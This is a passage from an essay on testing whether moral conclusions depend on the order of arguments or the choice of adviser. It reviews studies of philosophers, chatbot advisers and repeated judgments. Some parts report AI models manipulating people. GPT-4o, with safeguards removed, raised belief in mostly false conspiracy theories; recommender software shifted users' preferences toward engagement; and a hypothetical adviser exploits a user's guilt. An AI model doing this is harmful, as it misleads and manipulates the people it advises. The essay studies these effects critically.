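| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, so order had a small effect on Push and a fairly large one on Switch. Participants rated Push and Switch the same 24% of the time when Switch came first and 45% when it came second. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%.

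Each participant saw only one order, so the experiment can't show how the effect of order was spread across participants. For Push and Switch, the excess disagreement would be about 4 percentage points if order affected everyone equally, but 21 points if it completely reversed the answers of about a fifth of participants and didn't affect the rest.

The delay did make people think for longer, raising the median response time for the first case from 49 to 98 seconds. It also changed their conclusions. Only 39% of those who had to wait rated the two cases the same, compared with 54% of the others. But it didn't detectably reduce the effect of order. This is worrying for anyone who hopes that reflection removes drift, though a minute and a half is little time to reflect.

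Expertise didn't help either. Among the ethics specialists, 26% gave the same rating when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% of the other philosophers. The difference between these groups could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that specialists are worse. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the trolley problem were no less affected than the rest. Philosophers overall showed slightly smaller order effects than non-philosophers, but this could also be chance.

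Wording had an even larger effect. In one case, a disease will kill 800 people unless the government acts, and participants chose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. In the first such case they saw, 32% of philosophers preferred the gamble when the options described how many people would be saved, and 79% preferred it when the options described how many would die. Among the other participants, the shares were 43% and 83%.

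However, the earlier result about principles did not reappear. Among the philosophers, 59% of those who saw Switch first supported the doctrine of double effect, compared with 62% of those who saw it second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had made several changes, including adding the disease cases before the question about the doctrine. Only 66 philosophers who didn't already know about such research took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few to settle the matter.

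There was still some sign that context affects principles. Among philosophers who had judged Drop, 32% said it is morally better to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way than in a less personal one, compared with 22% of those who had judged Push.

### What the critics say

Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood object that most of these measurements don't compare people who have received the same information. A participant who rates Switch second has already thought about Push, and may have learned something from it that a participant who rates Switch first has not. Anna reasoned correctly in the Bayesian example, yet her opinion after one item was 50% in one order and 11% in the other.

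This is a serious objection. After seeing both cases, everyone might have settled on a rating of about 4.2 for Switch and 5.2 for Push, whichever they saw first. Nobody knows, because participants did not rate the first case again. Schwitzgebel replies that experts who have known these cases for years are unlikely to learn anything from seeing them once more. He adds that the question about the doctrine of double effect came after all the cases, so the objection does not apply to it. But the larger study failed to replicate the result for that question. So there is good evidence that order changes philosophers' answers along the way, but much weaker evidence that it changes their final verdicts.

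Horne and Livengood add that perception shows order effects too, and nobody stops trusting their eyes because of it. Schwitzgebel agrees that what matters is how large and common the effects are. He and Cushman found them in every type of case they tried, usually with 10% to 20% of opinions shifting. He doesn't think taking the test changes anyone's views permanently, but he worries that an opinion that shifts one way today could shift the other way tomorrow.

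Rini (2015), in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, makes a different criticism. Philosophers already know the trolley problem, so they should be able to remember what they think about it. Peter Singer, for example, wouldn't need to work out a new answer if asked whether we must save a drowning child. Philosophers whose answers depend on the order of the cases may therefore never have had a settled view on them. That would be harmless if they don't base theories on their reactions to these cases.

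Rini also distinguishes having better intuitions from using them better. An intuition that changes with the order of two cases may not be stable enough to count as one of Rawls's considered judgments. Philosophers could be as easily swayed as anyone else but better at knowing which of their reactions to ignore.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed the 2015 study partly in response to an early version of this criticism, so they asked participants about familiarity and stable opinions. Rini doubts these questions are enough, because people may not like to call their professional opinions unstable, and "stable" may mean different things to them. She would rather test philosophers who rely on particular intuitions in their own work and believe those intuitions are reliable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also doubt that the order of the cases would change the mind of someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson,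 who wrote classic papers on the trolley problem, but they haven't found the level of expertise at which the effect disappears.

Later work suggests that expertise may reduce some influences on moral judgment but not others. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021) describes an experiment that tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five kinds of framing, such as whether a question mentions the swimmers that an action would save or the fisherman that it would kill. All participants saw the cases in the same order, so the experiment doesn't directly test the effect of order.

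Overall, framing affected both groups. The effect was somewhat smaller for philosophers, but the difference was not significant. The saving-or-killing question had a clear effect only on laypeople. That result would not be significant after correcting for testing five effects at once, though Horvath and Wiegmann expect it to hold up. They conclude that nobody can tell by reflection alone which biases philosophers escape.

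### From minutes to months

This evidence comes from conditions very different from Anna's month. A recruitment notice for the research on philosophers, eCALS's *Researcher seeks participants for experiment on moral dilemmas* (2009), listed a test of about 15 to 20 minutes. The participants saw short cases in different orders and received no arguments. An argument can explain why a difference between two cases matters, or why it doesn't, so it might correct an order effect. It might also strengthen one if a person judges the second argument by principles she adopted because of the first.

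Time could also weaken or strengthen the effect of order. Anna might forget which argument came first and remember only which was better. Or an early conclusion might affect what she notices and whom she talks to until it is very hard to undo.

The order in which people meet cases may affect their judgments over decades. Michael Otsuka wondered in 2008 whether moral philosophers accept turning the trolley onto a track that loops back towards the five people only because they first met such cases in Thomson's discussion of the ordinary trolley problem. He showed undergraduates a case similar to Push and then a looping version of it, before they had seen the ordinary trolley problem. Most of those who gave an opinion thought killing the one person was impermissible in both cases.

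This was a show of hands in one lecture course, with no comparison group that saw the cases in the usual order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also took a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and found no strong relationship between the order in which authors present the cases and the views they reach. But this doesn't test Otsuka's idea very well, because most of these authors probably met the cases in the same order as students.

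### When order should matter

Some orders are bad because they make arguments hard to understand. If the adviser argues that mussels can't suffer because they lack a brain, and only explains a week later what brains have to do with pain, Anna may dismiss a good argument. Students would likewise learn less from a mathematics textbook if they read its chapters backwards, but that wouldn't make the textbook biased.

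A researcher can allow for this by using only orders in which each argument comes after any others Anna needs to understand it. If one of four arguments has to come before another, 12 of the 24 orders remain, and order-independence then means Anna reaches the same verdict in all 12.

Letting her go through everything twice would also help. If the only problem was that she heard the argument about mussels too early, she should understand it the second time, and the difference between the orders should shrink. A difference that remains after the second pass is more likely to be drift. Someone who rejected an argument in the first week and has defended that decision ever since may find it hard to judge the argument fairly, however well she now understands it.

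Sometimes the order is itself evidence. In Horne and Livengood's example, you learn something different from a face that smiles and then frowns than from one that frowns and then smiles. If a farmer denies using antibiotics and changes his story after an inspection, Anna learns more than if he had admitted using them before anyone asked. A Bayesian can respond differently to the two cases without breaking any rule, because an admission after an inspection is different evidence from an admission before it. The order is also evidence if Anna knows that her adviser always puts its best arguments first. In a test of order-independence, the researcher should therefore shuffle the arguments at random and tell her so.

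Deciding what counts as understanding is harder. An adviser might insist that Anna watch a slaughterhouse video before hearing any arguments, saying she can't understand them otherwise. If she can explain the arguments accurately and answer questions about them without having seen the video, she doesn't need it in the way she needed the lesson about brains. But some people would say that she doesn't really know what she is weighing until she has seen it, just as someone who has never been in pain doesn't fully understand why pain is bad. A farmer might say the same about spending a morning with contented pigs. If Anna's verdict depends on which of these experiences comes first, she can't work out which verdict to trust by calling both essential to understanding.

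## Reflecting with a different adviser

Anna's adviser chose which arguments she heard and when. To find out how much this mattered, a researcher would have her repeat the month with a different adviser, keeping her starting view and the question the same, and compare the two verdicts.

For a strict test, both advisers should present the same arguments in the same order, so that they differ only in things like tone, persistence and leaning. A researcher could arrange this with a script. Without a script, one adviser might spend a week on fish while the other never mentions them. The unscripted comparison is closer to what happens when people pick a chatbot, but a failure is harder to interpret, because one adviser may have told Anna something true and important that the other left out.

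### Arguing for the opposite

If Anna's two verdicts differ, she may wonder whether to accept either adviser's influence. She can test this by imagining the same adviser arguing for the opposite conclusion. If the adviser would have persuaded her just as easily that eating meat is fine, her change of mind is evidence only of the adviser's skill. In general, an influence is suspect if it would have worked equally well for any conclusion.

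In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) swapped the content in this way on questions with factual answers. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o argue for or against it. Participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

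| Version of GPT-4o | Average rise when it argued for the theory | Average fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |

An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, but the first two versions of the model were about as good at spreading them as at refuting them. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against, and considered the model about equally unbiased in both roles.

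With the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, but only 7% did when it argued for it, a difference that doesn't show in the averages. When the researchers told the model to be accurate, the share of clearly false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 23% to 6%, and those arguments lost about two-thirds of their effect. So the result of a content swap depends on both how gullible people are and what the adviser is allowed to say.

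A rule against false claims would help Anna too, because it would bar an adviser from telling her that pigs feel nothing. But two accurate advisers could still choose different facts to tell her, and she couldn't learn how to weigh those facts by checking whether they were true.

A researcher can also keep the advice the same and vary the reasons given for it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, had people consider everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others. An AI adviser recommended an answer and gave good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, though absurd reasons may have made advice less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to such advice if it seems good enough, and they find this worrying. A more charitable explanation is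 that participants thought of the good reasons themselves, since most people already know why it might be kind to offer someone the last slice of pizza.

An influence that works better for one conclusion than another isn't necessarily leading people to the truth. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries tended to move towards an AI's moral advice, especially when it was deontological. This may be because deontological advice is better or because people just like it more.

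The criterion has two more basic problems. First, many attachments that nobody would call brainwashing are also partly indifferent to content. Anna loves the town she grew up in, but she would have loved a different town if her parents had moved. Second, the usual reason to distrust such influences is that they don't reliably lead to true beliefs. A subjectivist can't give this reason about basic values, because they have no independent truth to appeal to.

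Some manipulation, however, works only because of its content. Suppose the adviser finds out that Anna feels guilty about a dog she neglected as a child, and mentions the dog whenever she hesitates. The criterion doesn't count this as suspect, because it would be useless for persuading her to keep eating meat, but it still exploits her guilt. The novel that turns altruists into egoists may be similar, if no other book could use the same trick to turn egoists into altruists.

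### Two advisers with different principles

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two moral advisers from GPT-4o. One argued from deontological principles, and the other from the utilitarian principle that the right act is whichever produces the most well-being overall.

The researchers measured their influence with a method called process dissociation. If Anna refuses to push a man off a bridge to save five people, she may care a great deal about not harming anyone, or she may care very little about the five. Her refusal alone doesn't show which. Participants therefore judged 20 harmful acts. Ten of them do more good than harm, so the two moral views conflict. The other ten involve similar harm but achieve less, and are wrong on both views.

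Let R₁ be the share of the less beneficial harms that a person rejects, and R₂ the share of the more beneficial ones. In the standard version of the method, her utilitarian inclination U and deontological inclination D are

U = R₁ − R₂

D = R₂ / (1 − U).

U is high if Anna rejects harm mainly when its benefits don't outweigh it. D is how often she rejects harm in the cases that U doesn't account for. If she rejects nine of the ten less beneficial harms and three of the ten more beneficial ones, U is 0.9 − 0.3, or 0.6, and D is 0.3/(1 − 0.6), or 0.75. If someone gives the utilitarian answer to every question, U is 1 and calculating D would mean dividing by zero, so Lyu and colleagues excluded the few people who did this.

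In their first study, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later, each discussed all 20 with one of the two advisers, assigned at random, and judged each dilemma after discussing it. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again. The scores below are standardized, so zero is the average over all participants and sessions.

| Adviser | Inclination | Before | With the adviser | Two weeks later |
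|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each group moved towards its adviser's principles and didn't change significantly on the other score. Right after the discussions, the groups differed by *d* = 0.90 in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.90 means that a random person with the deontological adviser would have a higher deontological score than a random person with the utilitarian one about 74% of the time. For the later difference of 0.53, this would be about 65%, compared with 50% if the adviser made no difference.

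The second study had 274 American participants and a single session. Some discussed the dilemmas with one of the advisers, while a control group judged them alone. Again each adviser moved people towards its own principles, and this time the deontological adviser also lowered their utilitarian scores.

Participants then rated 11 proposed policies that the advisers had not discussed, including compulsory vaccination, legal euthanasia and the torture of terrorists. The increase in deontological inclination seemed to reduce people's agreement with ten of them and their willingness to vote for all 11. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who are more worried about doing something wrong prefer to leave the law as it is. The increase in utilitarian inclination had no clear effect on support for any policy, perhaps because people who care about consequences can still disagree about what the consequences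 will be.

The policy results are less secure than the rest. They depend on a correlation between people's deontological scores and their policy views, and something else, such as religion, could explain part of it.

### What lasting change shows

Lyu and colleagues take the scores after two weeks as a sign that people internalized the arguments and weren't just going along with the adviser. This may be right, but participants judged the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed and may have remembered some of their answers.

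But people can internalize a mistake. Both groups kept much of their change, and they had changed in different directions. If one group had learned the right way to weigh harm against benefit, the other had learned a wrong way and kept it too. So the fact that a participant's new view lasted two weeks doesn't show which group she was in or whether she had discovered anything.

The two groups tended towards different verdicts on whether the same acts were acceptable. When a harm does more good than bad, a higher deontological score means rejecting it more often, and a higher utilitarian score means rejecting it less often. This is a problem for the view that both groups learned something true, one about rules and the other about outcomes, even though a person can raise both scores.

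A better reply is that one-sided advisers are a poor model of good advice. If one jury heard only the prosecution and another only the defence, they would probably reach different verdicts even if every juror reasoned perfectly. Ordinary chatbots also tend to be less one-sided. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) found that models from eight companies usually compared several moral frameworks and added many qualifications before choosing an answer.

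This is a good reason not to conclude that Anna would be as easy to move with a more balanced adviser. A researcher could test the reply by having each group talk to the other adviser afterwards. If the groups differed only because each had heard half of the arguments, most of the difference should disappear once everyone has heard both halves.

Balanced advice is also hard to define. The adviser could give each side equal time, but hardly anyone would want that in a conversation about whether slavery is wrong. It could give more time to the side with the better arguments, but then it would have to decide which side that is, and another adviser might decide differently.

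### Change compared with what?

If Anna reaches different verdicts with two advisers, a researcher can't tell from the difference alone which adviser changed her mind. One adviser may have talked her out of eating meat, or she may have been about to give it up anyway and the other persuaded her not to. To find out, the researcher needs a baseline, an estimate of how her views would have changed without either adviser.

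The first study by Lyu and colleagues had no group without an adviser. It measured everyone beforehand, but people's answers might have shifted a little anyway when they judged the dilemmas again. The second study had a control group, which lets us estimate how much each adviser contributed to the difference, although it took no measurement beforehand and relied on random assignment to make the groups similar. In deontological inclination, the groups with advisers ended up 0.73 apart. Most of that gap came from the deontological adviser, whose group was 0.63 above the control group, while the utilitarian adviser's group was only 0.10 below it. In utilitarian inclination, the groups with advisers were 1.21 apart, and the two advisers contributed almost equally.

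Choosing a baseline is harder over a month, because people's views change all the time. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues faced this problem in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), which studies software that chooses which videos or posts people see. They wanted to detect software that changes users' preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

The simplest baseline is whatever a person preferred at the start, but then every change looks suspicious. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare her with a version of herself who knew about all the available content and chose freely from it. Since nobody can observe that version, they instead estimate how her preferences would change if the software picked content at random, and call these changes natural preference shifts.

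In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, software trained to keep users engaged over the long run made their preferences converge on a single point. With random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. In a case like this, comparing users only with their own starting point would underestimate the software's influence. The researchers say they can't guarantee the same results with real people.

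For Anna, a similar baseline might be a month of randomly chosen articles about food. This isn't neutral either, because many food articles contain bacon recipes, and a random selection would reflect that. A month without any adviser would have its own influences, such as her friends and the adverts on the bus. So it would be better to use more than one baseline and trust a conclusion about the adviser's influence more if it holds for all of them.

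Even a perfect baseline would show only that the adviser caused the change, not that the change was drift. A good teacher also brings students to conclusions they wouldn't have reached alone. Carroll and colleagues treat a large departure from the baseline as a reason to investigate further, which seems right for Anna as well.

### Advisers who can say more

Two advisers with the same leaning can still have different effects if one is more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change participants' minds about UK policies. Elite competitive debaters who had prepared in advance moved participants about 8 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a baseline of chatting with an AI about something non-political. The AI systems moved participants nearly 5 points more than the debaters did.

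When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at a human speed and length, it lost this advantage over the debaters, who had by then received coaching. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

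This may partly reflect good reasoning, because a long list of relevant facts is a better reason to change one's mind than a short one. But false claims were linked to persuasion about as strongly as true ones, so some of the effect is probably drift. A fast adviser and a slow one might therefore lead Anna to different verdicts even if they agree about meat. A researcher comparing her advisers would have to match them for speed and length to isolate the effect of their leanings.

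The result also depends on when the final measurement is taken. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. Among the people who replied, the effect of the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. These were single conversations, typically about 14 minutes long, and nobody knows whether a month of conversations would have a more lasting effect.

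If the effect does fade, Anna's verdict might seem independent of her adviser a year later only because she has forgotten what both advisers told her. Forgetting wouldn't show that the original change was drift, since people forget good arguments as well as bad ones. A researcher should therefore record her verdict at the end of the month and again later.

### Advisers who agree with each other

So far the worry has been that advisers might lead Anna to different verdicts. They might also lead her to the same verdict because they are too similar, which is a form of shared bias. Neuman and colleagues gave their eight models some well-known dilemmas, and these were the answers:

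| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Divert a trolley to save five people? | 7 yes, 1 declined to choose |
| Push a man into its path to save them? | 6 no, 1 yes, 1 declined to choose |
| Steal a drug to save your wife's life? | 8 yes |
| Whom to leave out of a full lifeboat? | 4 an artist, 3 a grandmother, 1 a sailor |

The models also ranked five kinds of moral concern. All eight put care and fairness in the top two places and purity last. Neuman and colleagues think it's reasonable to expect that the models learned from much of the same text, but the companies don't publish enough about their training for anyone to check. The dilemmas are also so famous that a model may just repeat the usual discussion of them. Agreement here therefore doesn't guarantee agreement about Anna's own problem.

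Other evidence on whether models agree with each other is mixed. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that leading models agreed with each other on moral labels 91% of the time on average, compared with 88% for the human annotators. The models also matched the human majority closely, but they differed from people in the moral grounds they gave. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sachdeva and van Nuenen that found low agreement between models on everyday dilemmas. The two results may be compatible if models agree on clear cases and diverge on messy ones, but the studies used different models and materials.

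Advisers can also disagree and still share a bias. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with a representative sample of American adults. Models from different companies differed systematically in how they weighed moral concerns, but most gave more weight than the Americans did to concerns associated with liberals and less to those associated with conservatives. These results are preliminary because the samples of questions and answers were small. The average American also isn't a moral authority. But if the models do share a leaning, Anna could switch between them all year without noticing it.

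A standard formula from statistics shows how quickly similarity reduces the value of extra advisers. Suppose each adviser gives a numerical rating with some error, all the errors are equally large on average, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. Averaging *n* such advisers reduces random error only as much as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, eight advisers are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than two. Nobody knows the real correlation for moral advice, because calculating it would require knowing the right answers.

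There are probably better ways to vary the advisers than using chatbots from different companies. Lyu and colleagues produced two very different advisers from one model by changing its instructions. Anna could also talk to a pig farmer, a Jain monk and a friend who finds the subject boring, who would probably differ in more ways than three chatbots would.

Almost anyone will pass the test if the advisers are similar enough, and fail it if they are different enough. A researcher can allow for this by recording the verdict each adviser argues for and dividing the gap between Anna's verdicts by the gap between theirs. Suppose one adviser rates the wrongness of eating meat as 8 on a nine-point scale and the other rates it as 4. If Anna ends up at 6 with the first and 5 with the second, the gap between her verdicts is a quarter of the gap between theirs. If both advisers rate it as 7, there is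 no gap to divide by, and matching verdicts from Anna don't show how much she depends on her adviser.

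## Running the tests on people

After Anna has spent a month with one adviser, a researcher can't undo that month and start her again with another. She remembers the arguments, she no longer buys bacon, and she has told her friends why. The researcher has observed V(s, o, a) and wants to compare it with V(s, o′, a), but Anna no longer holds the starting view s.

A person takes only one path, so nobody observes what the other path would have done to her. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A simulated person might avoid this problem, because a program can start again from the same state. With real people, a researcher can present material in a different order to different people, ask the same people the same question repeatedly, or take everyone through both orders with a long gap in between.

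### Different people in each group

Suppose several hundred people who eat meat sign up, and a coin toss decides whether each of them hears about farms first or nutrition first. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. If 60% of one group end up condemning meat-eating and only 50% of the other, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, then the order changed the conclusions of at least some participants.

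But suppose exactly half of each group condemn eating meat. The order may not matter, because half of these people would condemn it either way and the other half would accept it either way. Or the order may matter to everyone, with half condemning it only if they heard about farms first and the other half only if they heard about nutrition first. Both cases would produce the same results.

In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) gives an almost identical example about a website, where half of the users shown the old version click and so do half of those shown the new one. He proves that, except in special cases, no amount of such data can reveal how many people a change harms. It would be a special case if everyone who heard about farms first condemned eating meat, because anyone in the other group who accepted it would then have to be sensitive to the order.

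If shares *p* and *q* of the two groups condemn eating meat, Kallus's result implies that the share of people whose verdict depends on the order is at least the difference between *p* and *q*, and at most the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*.

| Condemn eating meat, farms first | Condemn it, nutrition first | Share of people who are order-sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% to 100% |
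| 60% | 50% | 10% to 90% |
| 2% | 2% | 0% to 4% |

In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, 24% of participants rated Push and Switch the same in one order and 45% did in the other, so the share of people whose answer depends on the order could be anywhere from 21% to 69%. A comparison of groups can therefore prove that some people fail the test of order-independence, but it can rarely prove that most people pass.

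Excess disagreement has the same problem. For a group of reflectors, it is the average of (*p* − *q*)², where *p* and *q* are each person's own chances of condemning meat-eating under the two orders. A researcher who compares pairs of different people gets the square of the average difference instead. If the order moves half the group by +100 percentage points and the other half by −100, the researcher gets 0, while the correct value is 1.

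Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, make a similar complaint about research on how framing affects moral judgments. They argue that comparing different people can't by itself show how large these effects are, so they studied how the same person's judgments changed. They conclude that the results strengthen the case against trusting some of our moral judgments.

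A survey before the month begins can narrow the limits. Suppose half of the participants report in advance that they already feel uneasy about farms. In each order group, 90% of them condemn eating meat, compared with 10% of the rest, so the overall figure is still 50% in both groups. But by the formula above, at most 20% of each half can be order-sensitive, so the upper limit for everyone falls from 100% to 20%. The better the survey predicts people's verdicts, the more a researcher can learn from the comparison.

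A researcher can also assign advisers at random, as Lyu and colleagues did, but she can't assign starting views. She can observe whether farmers and vegetarians agree after the same month. If they don't, the reason may be their starting views, or that the farmers would lose their livelihood if they changed their minds.

### How many people it takes

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between *p* and *q* at the usual 5% significance level:

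*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

For 60% against 50%, this is about 385 people per group. For 55% against 50%, it is more than 1,500.

These figures are for two orders. Eight arguments can come in 40,320 orders, and testing each order on 385 people would take about 15.5 million participants. Researchers therefore have to sample the orders. They could give every participant a random order, then compare everyone who heard about farms before nutrition with everyone who heard about nutrition first. For any two arguments, about half the participants will hear each one first, so the same 770 people are enough to study all 28 pairs.

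With 28 comparisons at the 5% level, one or two will probably look significant even if the order never matters. Researchers can use a stricter threshold or say in advance which pairs they expect to matter. They may still miss more complicated effects, for example if the argument about fish persuades people only when it comes after both the argument about pain and the one about brains.

### Asking the same people again

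Even with enough people, a researcher needs to know how often verdicts change when nothing about the reflection has changed. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave people six dilemmas about whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five, then asked them again 6 to 8 days later. They changed the characters' names so that people would be less likely to recognise the stories. People answered on a scale from 1 (definitely should) to 7 (definitely should not).

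Among the 288 people in the final sample, 49% of answers changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The rate of these reversals varied from 8% to 20% across dilemmas. The reversals averaged 3.6 points, so most were more than small shifts around the midpoint. When 241 participants answered a third time, about a week later, 12% of their answers had crossed the midpoint since the second time.

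Some of these people could have changed their minds for good reasons, in which case the 14% would not all be noise. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs of this and found few. People who had good reasons to change should mostly have kept their new view, but those who reversed an answer the second time had about five times the odds of reversing one the third time. Only 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind, and they accounted for at most about 19% of the reversals. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people often don't know why they changed their minds, and someone who keeps going back and forth may be thinking hard about a difficult question.

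Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues (2017) offer a more optimistic reading in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* In their first study, 122 adults judged sacrificial dilemmas in two sessions at least eight days apart. People's average answers in the two sessions had a correlation of 0.66, the same as the overall correlation that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found. In two further studies, people made 32 judgments across eight contexts that affect how utilitarian answers are. Those who were more utilitarian than others in one context tended to be so in the rest, and their combined judgments were almost perfectly consistent.

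Both readings can be right, because errors cancel out when researchers average over many dilemmas. Someone who accepts the sacrifice in dilemmas 1, 2 and 3 one week and in dilemmas 3, 4 and 5 the next has the same average both times, although four of her five verdicts have reversed. The average is useful to a psychologist measuring how utilitarian a person is. It doesn't help Anna decide whether to eat meat, because she needs a verdict on that question alone and can't average it with her views on trolleys.

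The instability seems to extend beyond trolley problems. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that answers to two general moral questionnaires were about as stable as judgments about sacrificial dilemmas. But the instability depends on how contested a question is. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had people choose which of two patients should get a kidney, and repeated some choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In their second study, people departed from their own usual answer 12% to 14% of the time when the choice divided the participants, but 1% of the time or less when nearly everyone agreed.

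These figures need converting to show how often a person's repeated answers disagree. If someone departs from her usual answer 14% of the time, two of her answers picked at random will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). The figure for a whole group is somewhat lower if, as in this study, some people are much less consistent than others. A researcher can't take the noise level for one question from a study of another. Eating meat is a contested question, so Anna's verdict may well be among the noisier ones.

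Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar kidney study with more people and found that participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time. Some came to rely increasingly on the patient feature they considered most important. They may have been getting tired or working out what they cared about. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone can't show which, so researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

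None of this measures how often Anna would reach a different verdict if she relived her month. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which makes them look more stable than they are. A new answer may also be a response to something that happened between sessions. And these participants were judging hypothetical cases, often within seconds. Someone who spends a month thinking about her own dinner could reach a much more stable verdict, or a less stable one if she ends the month more aware of the arguments on both sides.

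### Both orders for everyone

In a crossover design, each participant goes through both orders, with a delay in between. Half start with one order and half with the other. Two more groups should each repeat a single order, so that the researcher can see how many people change their verdict even when the order stays the same.

If the first month had no lasting effect, this design could tell apart explanations that comparing groups can't. Each kind of population below would split 50–50 under both orders.

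| What people are like | Change verdict when the order is repeated | Change verdict when the order is switched |
|---|---|---|
| Half always condemn eating meat, half always accept it | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone depends on the order, half in each direction | 0% | 100% |
| Everyone's verdict is a coin toss | 50% | 50% |

Excess disagreement is the last column minus the middle one. Real results would be less tidy. If 14% of people who repeat an order change their verdict and 20% of those who switch do, the excess is 6 points. By the formula above, detecting it would take about 610 people in each group, all reflecting for two months.

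Starting half of the participants with each order also protects against changes that affect everyone over time. *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices* reports that people who judged moral dilemmas in two sessions found utilitarian solutions less acceptable overall in the second. If everyone in Anna's study started with the same order and became stricter in the second month, the researcher would wrongly attribute the change to the new order.

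The bigger problem is that the effect of the first month may not wear off. A woman who told her family in March that she would never eat meat again may stick to that in June out of pride. If most people do this, they will appear to pass the test because hardly anyone in any group changes their verdict.

Changing the order is especially difficult, because Anna has already heard all the arguments by the second month. Starting that month with the farms only changes the order of her reminders. The test of advisers suffers less from this, since she has never met the second adviser, but she may still answer its arguments with what the first one taught her.

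Just asking people again can change their answers. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases, and gave the two cases different ratings 62% of the time. When they judged the cases again, inconsistency fell by an average of 23% among people who saw the cases one at a time, as before, and by 38% among those who saw both cases of a pair on one screen. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that reflection improves moral judgment, but it also means that people start the second run having already begun to make their views more consistent.

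A longer delay gives people time to forget. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after 5 to 10 months, most of the effect of a single conversation had gone, so the delay might have to be most of a year. By then a participant's views may have changed for other reasons, such as having a baby. Comparison with the groups that repeat the same order helps to account for this, because their lives change too. The researcher could instead use a new question for the second month, such as whether zoos are wrong, but would then have to assume that people are about equally sensitive to order on both questions.

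### Reflection retreats

Since nobody can copy Anna, one proposal is to look for patterns across people instead. Researchers would hold moral reflection retreats and study how participants form convictions and decide how to reflect. They would first survey the participants at length and state their own hypotheses, then check whether clusters in the survey answers correlate with the conclusions participants reach.

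If people from the same cluster mostly agreed at the end of the retreat, but people from different clusters still disagreed, the differences they started with would have lasted, which would be evidence against convergence, at least within a week. If everyone reached the same verdict, they would have converged, though perhaps only because they had spent the week eating together and liked each other.

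The hardest result to interpret would be verdicts that varied a lot but were unrelated to the survey answers. The path might have mattered, the verdicts might be mostly noise, or the survey might have asked the wrong questions. To find out, the researchers would have to assign orders and advisers at random within the retreat. The survey would then also help narrow the limits on how many people are order-sensitive.

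The proposal seems practical on a small scale because detecting a correlation of 0.3 between a survey score and a final rating takes only about 85 people. Stating the hypotheses in advance matters because a long survey is likely to produce some correlations by chance. Among 20 scores unrelated to the final ratings, one would be expected to correlate significantly with them.

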